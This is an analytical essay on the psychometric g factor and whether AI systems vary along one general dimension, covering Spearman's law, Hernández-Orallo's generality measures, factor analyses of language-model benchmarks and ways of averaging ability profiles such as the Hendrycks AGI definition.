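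Yudkowsky's remark about the Wright brothers and a "Fly-Q" test for pigeons rests on a serious argument. Some pigeons fly faster or turn more tightly than others, and a factor analyst might well find one factor behind these differences. But almost every pigeon has wings and feathers, so a factor based on differences between pigeons would barely reflect them. Someone building the first aeroplane needed to know how birds stay up at all, and would have learned more by comparing pigeons with animals that can't fly.

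For AI researchers, the equivalent question is why people can learn so many things that chimpanzees can't, even though the two species share about 95% of their DNA and a human brain is only about three times as large. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people now fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales. Our ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so they can't have evolved special instincts for either.

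The way correlation is calculated supports the argument. The formula subtracts the group's average from every score, so an ability that adds the same amount to everyone's score has no effect on the correlation. Suppose four people score (90, 90), (90, 100), (100, 90) and (100, 100) on two tests, and four chimpanzees score (10, 10), (10, 20), (20, 10) and (20, 20). The correlation is 0 within each species, so neither has a g factor on these tests, but the correlation across all eight is 0.98. Researchers who study animals use g for a factor within a species and G for one between species.

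People who make the Fly-Q argument concede that g is some evidence for a general capacity. If people had no such capacity, IQ tests probably wouldn't find a common factor, and it would be odd that the mathematician John von Neumann outdid his contemporaries in several fields. But they think the gap between humans and chimpanzees is much better evidence. Even this concession may be too generous, because Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report that pigeons' performance has a general structure too. If pigeons have something like g and still can't learn algebra, having g can't be what separates people from other species.

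The argument goes too far if it means that differences between individuals never reveal how something works. Comparing healthy pigeons with pigeons that had lost their flight feathers would quickly show what the feathers do, and psychologists learn from brain injuries in much the same way. Comparing species also has a weakness, because people differ from chimpanzees in many ways at once and the comparison doesn't identify which of them matter. *If Anyone Builds It* grants that there is no mature formal theory of generality and offers an illustration instead. Alice memorises the routes she needs in a new town, while Beth learns the map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can get to places she has never been. Their scores on familiar routes wouldn't reveal this difference.

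### One solver in two groups

In the following example, one solver scores 65 on each of two tests. A researcher first groups it with two solvers that differ mainly in overall level, then with two that have opposite strengths.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The solver | 65 | 65 |
| First group: weak solver | 30 | 35 |
| First group: strong solver | 90 | 95 |
| Second group: better at test 1 | 80 | 50 |
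| Second group: better at test 2 | 50 | 80 |

In the first group, the correlation between the tests is 0.995, so one factor accounts for nearly all the variation in scores. In the second, it is −1, so there is no positive manifold. If the researcher combines all five solvers, it is 0.60. The solver's record is the same in all three groups, so the correlation can't describe how that solver works.

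Psychometricians don't extract g from three people, and in large, varied samples of people the positive manifold is much less fragile than the example suggests. But AI systems have no natural population to sample, and anyone can copy a program. Adding ten copies of a program that scores 95 and 10 to the first group changes the correlation from 0.995 to −0.39. Whoever compiles a list of AI systems therefore has a lot of influence over whether a general factor appears.

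### One person on a hundred days

Psychologists can also look for a general factor within one person. People think better on some days than on others, so if someone takes the same tests every day, psychologists can calculate how the scores on each pair of tests correlate across days. This correlation may differ from the one across people. For example, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practiced more, but a typist who hurries makes more mistakes than usual.

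*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* uses data from the COGITO project, in which 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did twelve mental tasks in about 100 daily sessions, spread over 197 days on average. Their performance varied reliably from day to day. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* states its finding in its title. This difference is expected because genes, birth weight and schooling contribute to the differences between people but don't change from one day to the next.

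This is better evidence against reading g as a description of one mind than any invented example. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* goes further and argues that correlations between people are not enough to identify the processes behind intelligent thinking. But daily fluctuations don't reveal those processes directly either. If a bad night's sleep lowered all of someone's scores, the scores would correlate across days, and the common factor would be tiredness. An ability that stayed constant from day to day would not show up in these data, just as wings don't show up in a Fly-Q test.

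### Whether g can guide research on general AI

In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) say the answer depends on what researchers are trying to build. They distinguish the psychometric g, a statistical factor, from a neurocognitive g, which would be a general mechanism in the brain. They also distinguish emulating human intelligence, where only the behaviour has to match, from simulating it, where the underlying processes have to match too.

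They think a project that emulates human intelligence can use the psychometric g, because IQ tests, along with others such as Turing's, could help to evaluate its behaviour. For a project that simulates human intelligence, it would matter whether the neurocognitive g exists, which they doubt. They report that many of the findings linking IQ to properties of the brain fail to replicate, and that spurious correlations are widespread. One theory locates g in the parietal and frontal regions of the brain, but most current theories explain intelligence by several distinct processes rather than a single general one.

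They conclude that AI systems modelled on a general factor would inherit the theory's weaknesses, and that building a general-purpose mechanism may be the wrong strategy. Their example is AI researcher Pei Wang's proposal for a system in which one flexible component runs many specialised programs.

The first lesson seems right, but the second doesn't follow. If everybody had the same general mechanism to the same degree, it would cause no differences between people, and studies of IQ and the brain wouldn't detect it. Even if the human brain has no such mechanism, a machine might still work well with one, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

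Their suggestion about IQ tests also needs care, because a person's high score is informative about their performance on other tests only because of the positive manifold. No one can assume that a machine with a high score will do well on other tests, as Dowe and Sanghi's program showed. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI system may make errors that look absurd to people and still have outstanding general intelligence, so a few such errors don't show that a system lacks it.

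Psychometricians can reply that g was never meant to describe how a mind is built. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* acknowledges that g is a dominant predictor of how people differ in education, careers, health and even length of life. A pigeon racer could likewise use a test of flying ability without knowing any aerodynamics. Even van der Maas and colleagues accept g as a summary, provided no one takes it for a single process. This is a good defence of using g to compare people, and it gives AI researchers a reason to look for similar patterns among their systems, but it doesn't help them work out what to build.

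### Measuring generality in a single solver

A person's g score doesn't show how evenly they succeed across tasks. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two agents that both average 0.80 on five tasks. One scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75. The other scores 1 on every task except the third, where it scores 0.

The first agent seems more general, and the variance of its scores is much lower, at 0.002 compared with 0.16. But this comparison assumes that the tasks are equally hard. If the third task is far harder than the others, the second agent's scores are what we would expect from an agent with good general ability that has reached its limit. Variance can't show how general an agent is when every answer is either right or wrong, because it then depends only on the average. An agent that gets 80% of its answers right has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, whichever questions it fails.

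Hernández-Orallo's solution is to plot each agent's success against difficulty. The curve $\psi(h)$ is the share of problems of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. The agent's capability, $\Psi$, is the area under this curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

Generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a step, with success on everything up to some difficulty and failure on everything beyond it. To measure this, he first calculates $M$, which weights each success by its difficulty, and then the spread, $S$:

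$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \qquad\qquad S = \sqrt{2M-\Psi^2}$$

Generality is $1/S$, where $S$ is the spread. If the curve is a perfect step, $M$ is half of $\Psi^2$, so the spread is 0 and generality is infinite. If the curve never rises, we can imagine that the agent's breaking point varies from problem to problem, and the spread is the standard deviation of those breaking points. In the simple item response model, every solver's curve has the same steepness, so no solver can be more general than another.

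In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues added a version that runs from −1 to 1. If the hardest problem has difficulty $q$, normalised generality is

$$\gamma = 1-\frac{S^2}{\Psi(q-\Psi)}$$

Four agents attempt problems with difficulties from 0 to 10. If there are equally many problems at every difficulty, each agent solves half of them.

| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
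|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6, nothing above | 5 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Half of the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing below 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

An agent can become more capable without becoming less general. If the second agent improved to solve everything up to 7 and half of the problems from 7 to 9, its capability would rise to 8 and its spread would still be 1. High generality also makes an agent predictable. Anyone who knows the hardest problem the first agent can solve knows that it can solve all the easier ones.

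Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried the measures on people, animals and programs. They gave 23 mazes to 496 people, who had to find a route that collected as many dots as possible. Average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of the people had a negative score, meaning they tended to fail on easier mazes than the ones they solved. No factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, so the population had no dominant general factor, even though some individuals scored very high on generality.

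They also reanalysed results from Hernández-Orallo's C-test, the letter-series test that preceded the anytime test, and added 12 artificial systems. The 48 people had an average normalised generality of 0.45. Two programs that look for regular steps through the alphabet were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with such steps but missed simpler series with another kind of pattern.

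Ten rats had to pick out a new smell from those they had already encountered, with up to 72 smells to remember. Most of the rats had a generality close to zero, because their success fell only slightly as the number of smells rose. They didn't remember every smell up to some number and none beyond it, although researchers often describe performance on this task by such a memory span. In a fourth test, people, macaques and neural networks saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects it showed. People were the most general. People and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest pictures, but none of the six networks did.

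The measure meets the objection that g is a property of a group, but it has two problems. First, it doesn't distinguish specialisation from inconsistency. An agent that solves every verbal problem and no spatial ones may have the same flat curve as one that gets a random half of everything right. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 definition addresses this by counting an agent as able to do a task only if its expected score is above a threshold, but estimating that score requires giving the agent the same task many times, so twenty-three mazes attempted once each aren't enough.

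The second, more serious problem is that measured generality depends on the scale of difficulty. A pocket calculator has low generality on a scale based on what children find hard, but may look perfectly general within arithmetic on a scale based on the number of arithmetic steps. The team based some of its scales on features of the problems, such as the number of smells to remember, and others on how often other solvers succeeded. The second kind makes the measure depend on a population again. Two people who want to compare results have to agree on a scale first, just as they would have to agree on a reference machine for universal intelligence.

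### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

If generality and capability are separate, abler solvers might be more general, less general or neither. Spearman studied a related question in groups of people and found that mental tests had an average correlation of 0.78 among people of low ability but only 0.47 among people of normal ability. If the tests within each group had equal loadings, g would explain 78% of the variance in the first group and 47% in the second. Spearman's law of diminishing returns generalises this result, stating that test scores correlate less strongly among abler people.

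*How Specific Abilities Might Throw ‘g’ a Curve* explains the usual rationale by comparing g to fuel. A shortage impairs everything that runs on it, so a person with little g does badly on all kinds of tasks. A person with plenty of g is less limited in this way, so specific talents matter more.

Researchers now often test the law with a curve instead of dividing people into groups. As *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* describes, they add a squared term to Spearman's equation and check whether its coefficient is negative. Suppose that a test score is

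$$x = 0.7\,g - 0.1\,g^2 + s$$

where the specific part, $s$, has a variance of 0.51. For people one standard deviation below the average on g, a small increase in g raises the score at a rate of 0.9. For people one standard deviation above it, the rate is 0.5. If g varied by the same amount around each of these points, it would explain roughly 61% of the variance at the lower one and 33% at the higher one.

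The differences in real data are usually smaller. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores. The main component of seven other tests accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. The gap was about 7 percentage points when the children were divided by spatial ability and about 5 when they were divided by numerical ability.

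The broadest evidence comes from *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017), which combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. It found support for the law and for the separate claim that the structure of abilities varies with age. However, some large samples don't fit the law well. *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* (Arden and Plomin, 2007) tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. As the law predicts, the main component always explained more of the variance in the less able half, but after age 7 the difference was mostly not statistically significant. Norming samples for recent Wechsler scales in several countries showed no sign of the law.

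A meta-analysis also can't remove a bias that most of its studies share, and ordinary testing could produce the pattern by itself in at least three ways. One is that able people may differ less from one another. On a test with a g loading of 0.8, g contributes 0.64 to the variance and everything else contributes 0.36. If the variance of g is half as large among able people, g contributes 0.32 and its share falls from 64% to 47%, although g affects each person's score exactly as before.

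Another possibility is that the tests are too easy for able people, who can answer many questions without much thought. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) describes an experiment in which Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov gave harder problems to the abler group. That group then had the higher correlations, contrary to Spearman's law.

The third is that some people may have scored low because of a disturbance such as illness, low motivation or trouble with the language. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated people whose scores suffered from such disturbances to varying degrees. Someone who is ill does badly on every test, so these people fall into the low group and raise its correlations. The simulation reproduced the law, including under some of the more modern criteria. This doesn't prove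 that disturbances caused the results in real studies, but it shows that the pattern alone can't establish Spearman's explanation. The pattern probably exists in many human samples, but it is much less certain that it reflects anything about how able minds work.

### The law in populations of AI agents

Hernández-Orallo tested the law on programs, whose scores can't be affected by illness or boredom. His first population was the 23 programs in a 2015 competition for playing unfamiliar video games. There were 49 games with five levels each, and he counted each level as a separate task, for a total of 245. Each program attempted every task five times, for 28,175 attempts in all.

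The tasks had a very weak positive manifold on average. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.106, and 58% of the correlations were positive. One factor accounted for 22% of the variance. A program that was good at one game was therefore only slightly more likely to be good at another, even though the competition was meant to encourage general players.

He then ranked the programs by average performance, formed overlapping groups from the weakest to the strongest, and calculated the average correlation within each group. If the law held, the correlations should have fallen as ability rose. He found no clear trend. He also tried giving harder tasks to the stronger groups, as Fogarty and Stankov had done. The games' own levels had almost no relation to how often the programs won, so he measured difficulty by the programs' failure rate instead. The correlations then rose slightly with ability,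 but the trend was significant for only two of the six group sizes he tried.

His second population was 400 short programs that he generated at random. Each program moved along a ring of 21 cells containing ones and zeros and could change the cells as it went. One of 256 fixed rules also changed the cells at every step. A program earned more reward when it had more ones around it. The average correlation between the 256 rules was 0.125. For some group sizes, it fell slightly as ability rose, but the variance within the groups fell in almost the same way, so the lower correlation may not support the law.

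The positive correlations and the general factor in the first version came mostly from a single strategy. A program that kept writing ones did well under most rules, whether or not it responded to anything. Hernández-Orallo therefore rewarded zeros instead of ones in half of the tasks and let the programs detect their rewards so that they could respond. With 256 random programs, the average correlation was then 0.004, and one factor explained 1% of the variance. When he matched tasks to ability, the correlations rose very slightly in the stronger groups.

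The two experiments don't support the law, but they aren't strong evidence against it. Twenty-three programs are very few for estimating almost 30,000 correlations, and the random programs were barely competent. As Hernández-Orallo notes, programs this weak may have nothing to saturate yet. He suggests that AI might follow the opposite law, with correlations growing as systems become more able, if the tasks are hard enough for them, but his data don't establish this. Factor analyses of language models use far more capable systems, but which systems to include in the population is still a problem.

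The 2021 work also made it possible to test whether more capable individuals are less general. In the maze data, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03, which is practically zero. Among the people who took the letter-series test it was 0.36, so the more capable people were somewhat more general. In the picture task it was 0.92, but that figure is based on only eight groups of solvers, and the team warned that the design of the task may have caused it. They found a clear negative relationship only among 419 programs for classifying flowers, and only with one of the two difficulty measures they tried.

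Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues took these results as evidence against the law, once it is restated in terms of individuals. The restatement matters because a group's correlations can weaken without anyone in it becoming less general in this sense. If able people all had steep curves that ended at nearly the same difficulty, they would all be highly general, but the small differences between them could come mostly from luck and specific talent. Their scores on different tests would then correlate weakly, as Spearman found.

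## Do AI systems vary along one general dimension?

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that intelligence is a useful single concept in debates about AI. A reply on the forum LessWrong compared intelligence to a "football quotient". If fast footballers also tend to be strong and to pass well, a statistician could calculate a football quotient for each player, and a coach could use it to pick a decent team. But the coach could raise a player's quotient only by improving their speed, strength or passing.

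The counter-reply is that AI systems, unlike footballers, may have a counterpart to g in compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. When developers add more compute, the resulting system usually gets better at many tasks at once. Researchers can test this idea much as they would test the theory that a single resource causes g in people. If it is right, language models should have a strong general factor, and most of it should disappear when researchers compare models of the same scale.

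### Factor analyses of language models

Researchers look for a general factor by treating each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a standard set of problems for AI systems) as a test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes the first such analysis, which Burnell and colleagues published in 2023. They had only 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They settled on three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. This three-factor model fitted the data poorly, as they had expected with so small a sample.

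Ilić and Gignac (2024) had far more data, starting with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that runs openly available models through the same tests. They cut these to 591, mainly by removing near-duplicates. They first tried to group the benchmarks by human abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but this didn't fit the data. A general factor behind every benchmark, plus a second factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, did fit. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and explained 65.6% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac thought the benchmarks measured achievement more than intelligence, which agrees with Gignac's view that only new problems test intelligence.

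The 2026 studies include newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A standard check indicated a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks.

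| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of total variance |
| Ruan and colleagues (2024) | 77 | 7 | About 80% of total variance (component) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance (component) |

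These percentages aren't directly comparable. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their total variance as possible, including variance from luck and from abilities that only one test needs. Factor analysis is designed to leave those out. In the earlier example with vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and digits, g explained 43.5% of the variance, but the first principal component of the same four tests would explain 57%. So part of the gap between 90% and the 40 to 50% that psychologists usually report for g comes from the difference in method.

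A larger part of the general factor probably comes from the sample. A psychologist who gave the same tests to children aged four to eighteen, without adjusting for age, would also find a very large general factor. Collections of language models similarly mix small and old models with large and new ones. Many of the models are also related. Kearns used nearly every model on a later version of the leaderboard, and these 4,395 models had at most 64 distinct architectures. The effective number of independent models is therefore much smaller than the total.

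### Does the factor only reflect progress over time?

Later models tend to be better at everything, and this alone could produce a large general factor. Suppose release date explains 60% of the variance on each of five benchmarks and the scores are otherwise unrelated. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.6, and the first component explains 68% of the variance, even though a model that beats its contemporaries on one benchmark is no more likely to beat them on another.

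Krakauer checked for this. Release date explained 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and up to 72% on other benchmarks, the highest being GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis using each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation fell only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive. In the invented example they would have dropped to zero, so progress over time explains only part of the factor. The adjustment doesn't remove other differences between models released at the same time, such as size or their developers' budgets.

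The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a comparison of four periods. His benchmarks were GSM8K, MMLU (general knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
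| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor was strongest while every developer improved models in the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, and that it weakened as developers specialised, for example by building models that reason at length before answering or by giving models extra training in code.

The last row can't support this because it is based on only four models. If four models got random scores on four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would still explain roughly 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer acknowledges that his significance test can't be applied to this period and that the evidence for a second factor there is only descriptive.

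That evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper gives the second component an eigenvalue of 1.88, and a common rule of thumb counts a component as a real factor if its eigenvalue is above 1, meaning that it explains more variance than a single benchmark has. But the paper's method of calculation inflates eigenvalues in small samples. The appendix has lower values for the two middle periods (0.24 instead of 0.28 for the eight models, for example), and the same correction reduces 1.88 to 1.41. That is still above 1, but this is unremarkable because four models allow only three components, whose eigenvalues must add up to 4.

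The drop from 92% to 80% is better supported. On five benchmarks it was slightly larger, from 92% to 77%. But both results still come from comparing eight models with seven, or seven with seven. With seven models, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.05 to 0.96. With eight models, the interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.53 to 0.98, almost all of which lies within the first interval.

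A real drop could also occur because the benchmarks have become too easy. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores bunch together, and the remaining differences are mostly noise. Giving able people tests that are too easy creates the same problem, which can imitate Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Krakauer notes that saturated benchmarks become useless for factor analysis. Harder benchmarks and more models from each period would show whether developers have specialised.

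He also reports that the general factor's direction shifted by 6.4 degrees, changing the benchmarks' weights, when the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample. Removing that model alone from the full sample shifts the factor by 5.6 degrees, so the change mostly reflects a single unusual model.

### Hidden trade-offs

Krakauer then subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the residual scores were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs between a model's strengths in different areas.

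But subtracting the first component produces negative correlations by itself. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on another. If the remaining scores vary equally on every benchmark, the average correlation must be −0.25. Krakauer's −0.24 is almost exactly that, so it isn't evidence of trade-offs.

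The positive correlations are more informative because they go against this built-in tendency. The remaining correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate science, and 0.53 between school maths and programming. These may reflect group factors like those in human test batteries. School maths and graduate science showed the strongest apparent trade-off, but when Krakauer removed only the time trend, even they had a positive correlation of 0.47, meaning that models ahead of their time on one tended to be ahead on the other.

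### Ability, size, shared data or contaminated tests

A general factor can appear without measuring the ability researchers have in mind. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and Kearns applies two of their requirements to AI benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and less with tests of other abilities. If one mathematics benchmark correlates as highly with a history quiz as with a second mathematics benchmark, there is little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

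Kearns used data from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include parsing logical formulas, detecting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of drawing code produces. A standard factor analysis of 19 tasks found one dominant factor, with 72% of the common variance. A curve based on each model's number of parameters (its adjustable numbers, the usual measure of its size) explained 47% of the variation in this factor. When Kearns added size to the analysis and allowed for the curved relationship between ability and scores, he found three factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. He concludes that differences in model size had created the false appearance of a general factor.

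His results don't support such a strong conclusion. When he ran the analysis with the curve but without size, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%. So the dominant factor split because he transformed the scores, and adding size made almost no difference. The factors in his model can also correlate with one another, so there could still be a general factor above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy.

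A simpler calculation in the same thesis suggests, by contrast, that size doesn't fully explain the correlations. Kearns removed the effect of size from each task separately and recalculated the correlations. The average fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. If size were the whole explanation, the correlations should have fallen to about zero.

He also tested how well size predicts performance on a task left out of the analysis. For each of the 19 tasks, he fitted his predictions to the lower-scoring 80% of models and tested them on the top 20%. Size alone gave an average squared error of 3.56. Five ability scores based on the other 18 tasks gave 1.16, and five principal components gave 1.47 (the difference wasn't statistically significant). A model's results on other tasks therefore contain a lot of information that its size doesn't.

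Even so, model size is a better candidate for a single cause than anything known in people. It explained 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor and 47% in Kearns's, whereas a correlation of 0.4 between brain size and intelligence explains only 16%. The counter-reply to the football quotient was also about compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on a lot of text may have used more compute than a larger one. Compute may therefore explain more of the variation than Kearns's figures suggest, but we can't conclude from them that it explains everything.

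Model size and ability can both explain the general factor. If larger models can solve more kinds of problems, the factor measures an ability, and size is one of its causes. Similarly, older children are better at reading and arithmetic partly because they are older, but these are still real abilities.

Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which might make their scores correlate without any common mechanism. But data that every model has seen can't explain why some models do better than others. Only differences in the data can, such as one developer having more text or filtering it better. These differences could well contribute to the general factor, and none of these analyses measures them.

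Contamination is harder to dismiss. It occurs when a model's training data include the test questions, so the model can answer from memory. If this affected only one benchmark, it would usually weaken that benchmark's correlations with the others. But suppose half of all models trained on every test and gained 20 points on each, while scores otherwise varied independently with a standard deviation of 10. Any two tests would then correlate at 0.5. The first component of five such tests would explain 60% of the variance, and it would measure only which models had seen the questions.

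Kearns discusses contamination but doesn't test for it. The best evidence against it as a complete explanation comes from Haznitrama and colleagues, who adapted three tests that psychologists use to study specific mental abilities. The model completes a pattern in one test, searches boxes for hidden tokens in another, and sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning in the third. The researchers generated some of the pattern puzzles with a program, so models can't have memorised those answers. Across ten models, the average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97, but contamination of the standard benchmarks alone is unlikely to produce one as high as 0.86.

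### The case for an ability profile

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, co-written by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, argues against linear models of intelligence, which rank every mind on a single scale. An AI system can be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at another. On the paper's view, general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and any single number for it depends on an arbitrary choice of how to weight those goals and environments.

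A large general factor among language models doesn't rebut this argument. The factor describes how models differ from one another, and they can differ mainly along a dimension that doesn't describe the differences within any human population. The results from Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that many models do differ in this way. In an earlier study, people got 81% of the pattern puzzles right when they saw them as pictures. Nine volunteers got 43% right on a multiple-choice version made of letters and symbols. The models, by contrast, did better on text than on pictures.

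In the box-searching test, people struggled mainly to remember where they had looked, and they scored about 98% with a written record of their moves. The models had the full record from the start, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score on a picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

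Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tests were hard for each person and model. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had correlations with people of 0.72 and 0.79, but those of the other eight models were near or below zero. No single order of difficulty fits both people and those eight models, so an item response model with one ability score can't describe them all. However, the human samples were small, with at most 11 people. Models may also become more like people as they improve, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest tested.

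An ability profile shows these differences separately instead of combining them into one number. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten areas based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth 10% of the total score.

| Area (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
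|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The profile is more useful than the total because it shows that GPT-5 had caught up with educated adults in mathematics and writing but couldn't store new memories. In a typical memory question, the system has to summarise the ending of a story that the user showed it the day before. Improving GPT-5's mathematics could not have raised its total, because the score in each area is capped at the level of an educated adult. For the same reason, the total can't measure how far a system exceeds human ability.

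The ten areas in this definition come from research on g, but the definition doesn't use g itself. Unlike Gignac and Szodorai's definition, it defines a capacity, because it compares one system's performance with a fixed standard.

The ten areas are still open to question because psychologists derived them from differences between people. Ilić and Gignac couldn't fit similar categories to language models, and Kearns argues that researchers shouldn't import whole theories of human cognition in this way. That is a good objection to treating the areas as the parts of an artificial mind. It matters less for Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to check whether a system can do what an educated adult can do. A checklist of human abilities can test that even if AI abilities cluster differently. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework also assesses AI systems on separate faculties instead of looking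 for a common factor.

### Averaging an uneven profile

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the ten scores up. With an ordinary average, excellent mathematics can make up for having no memory, and a system could get 90% while completely lacking one of the abilities that supposedly define general intelligence. He proposes a family of averages that treat weak areas more or less severely:

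$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in area $i$ and $n$ is the number of areas. When $p$ is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. When $p$ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more. As $p$ falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

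The choice of average can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, system A is excellent in three areas and very poor in the fourth, while system B is mediocre in most of the four.

| | Knowledge | Reasoning | Vision | Memory | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 52 |
| System B | 80 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 61 | 60 |

The right ranking depends on the work. Suppose each score is the chance of completing a step that needs that ability. If a job consists of separate tasks that each need one ability, and all four kinds are equally common, A completes 70% of the tasks and B completes 61%. If every job needs all four steps to succeed, A completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7% of jobs, and B completes 13%. The geometric mean always gives the same ranking as this product. For an employer who never needs the memory step, A is the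 better choice regardless of either average.

Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (He starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table.) To support the 24% figure, he notes that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the video-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark of school mathematics would have supported a much higher figure.

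The stricter averages also have a problem with zeros. GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0, however good it is at everything else. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a hundredth instead would give about 39%. The choice of replacement is arbitrary, since no test of memory could distinguish a millionth of human ability from none, but it can more than double the result. Fourati also considers a future model that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

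It is also unclear how finely to divide abilities. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one of its five parts, adapting to hidden rules. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the five parts is only 19%. Anyone who divides abilities finely enough will find a zero somewhere and can bring the whole score down to almost nothing.

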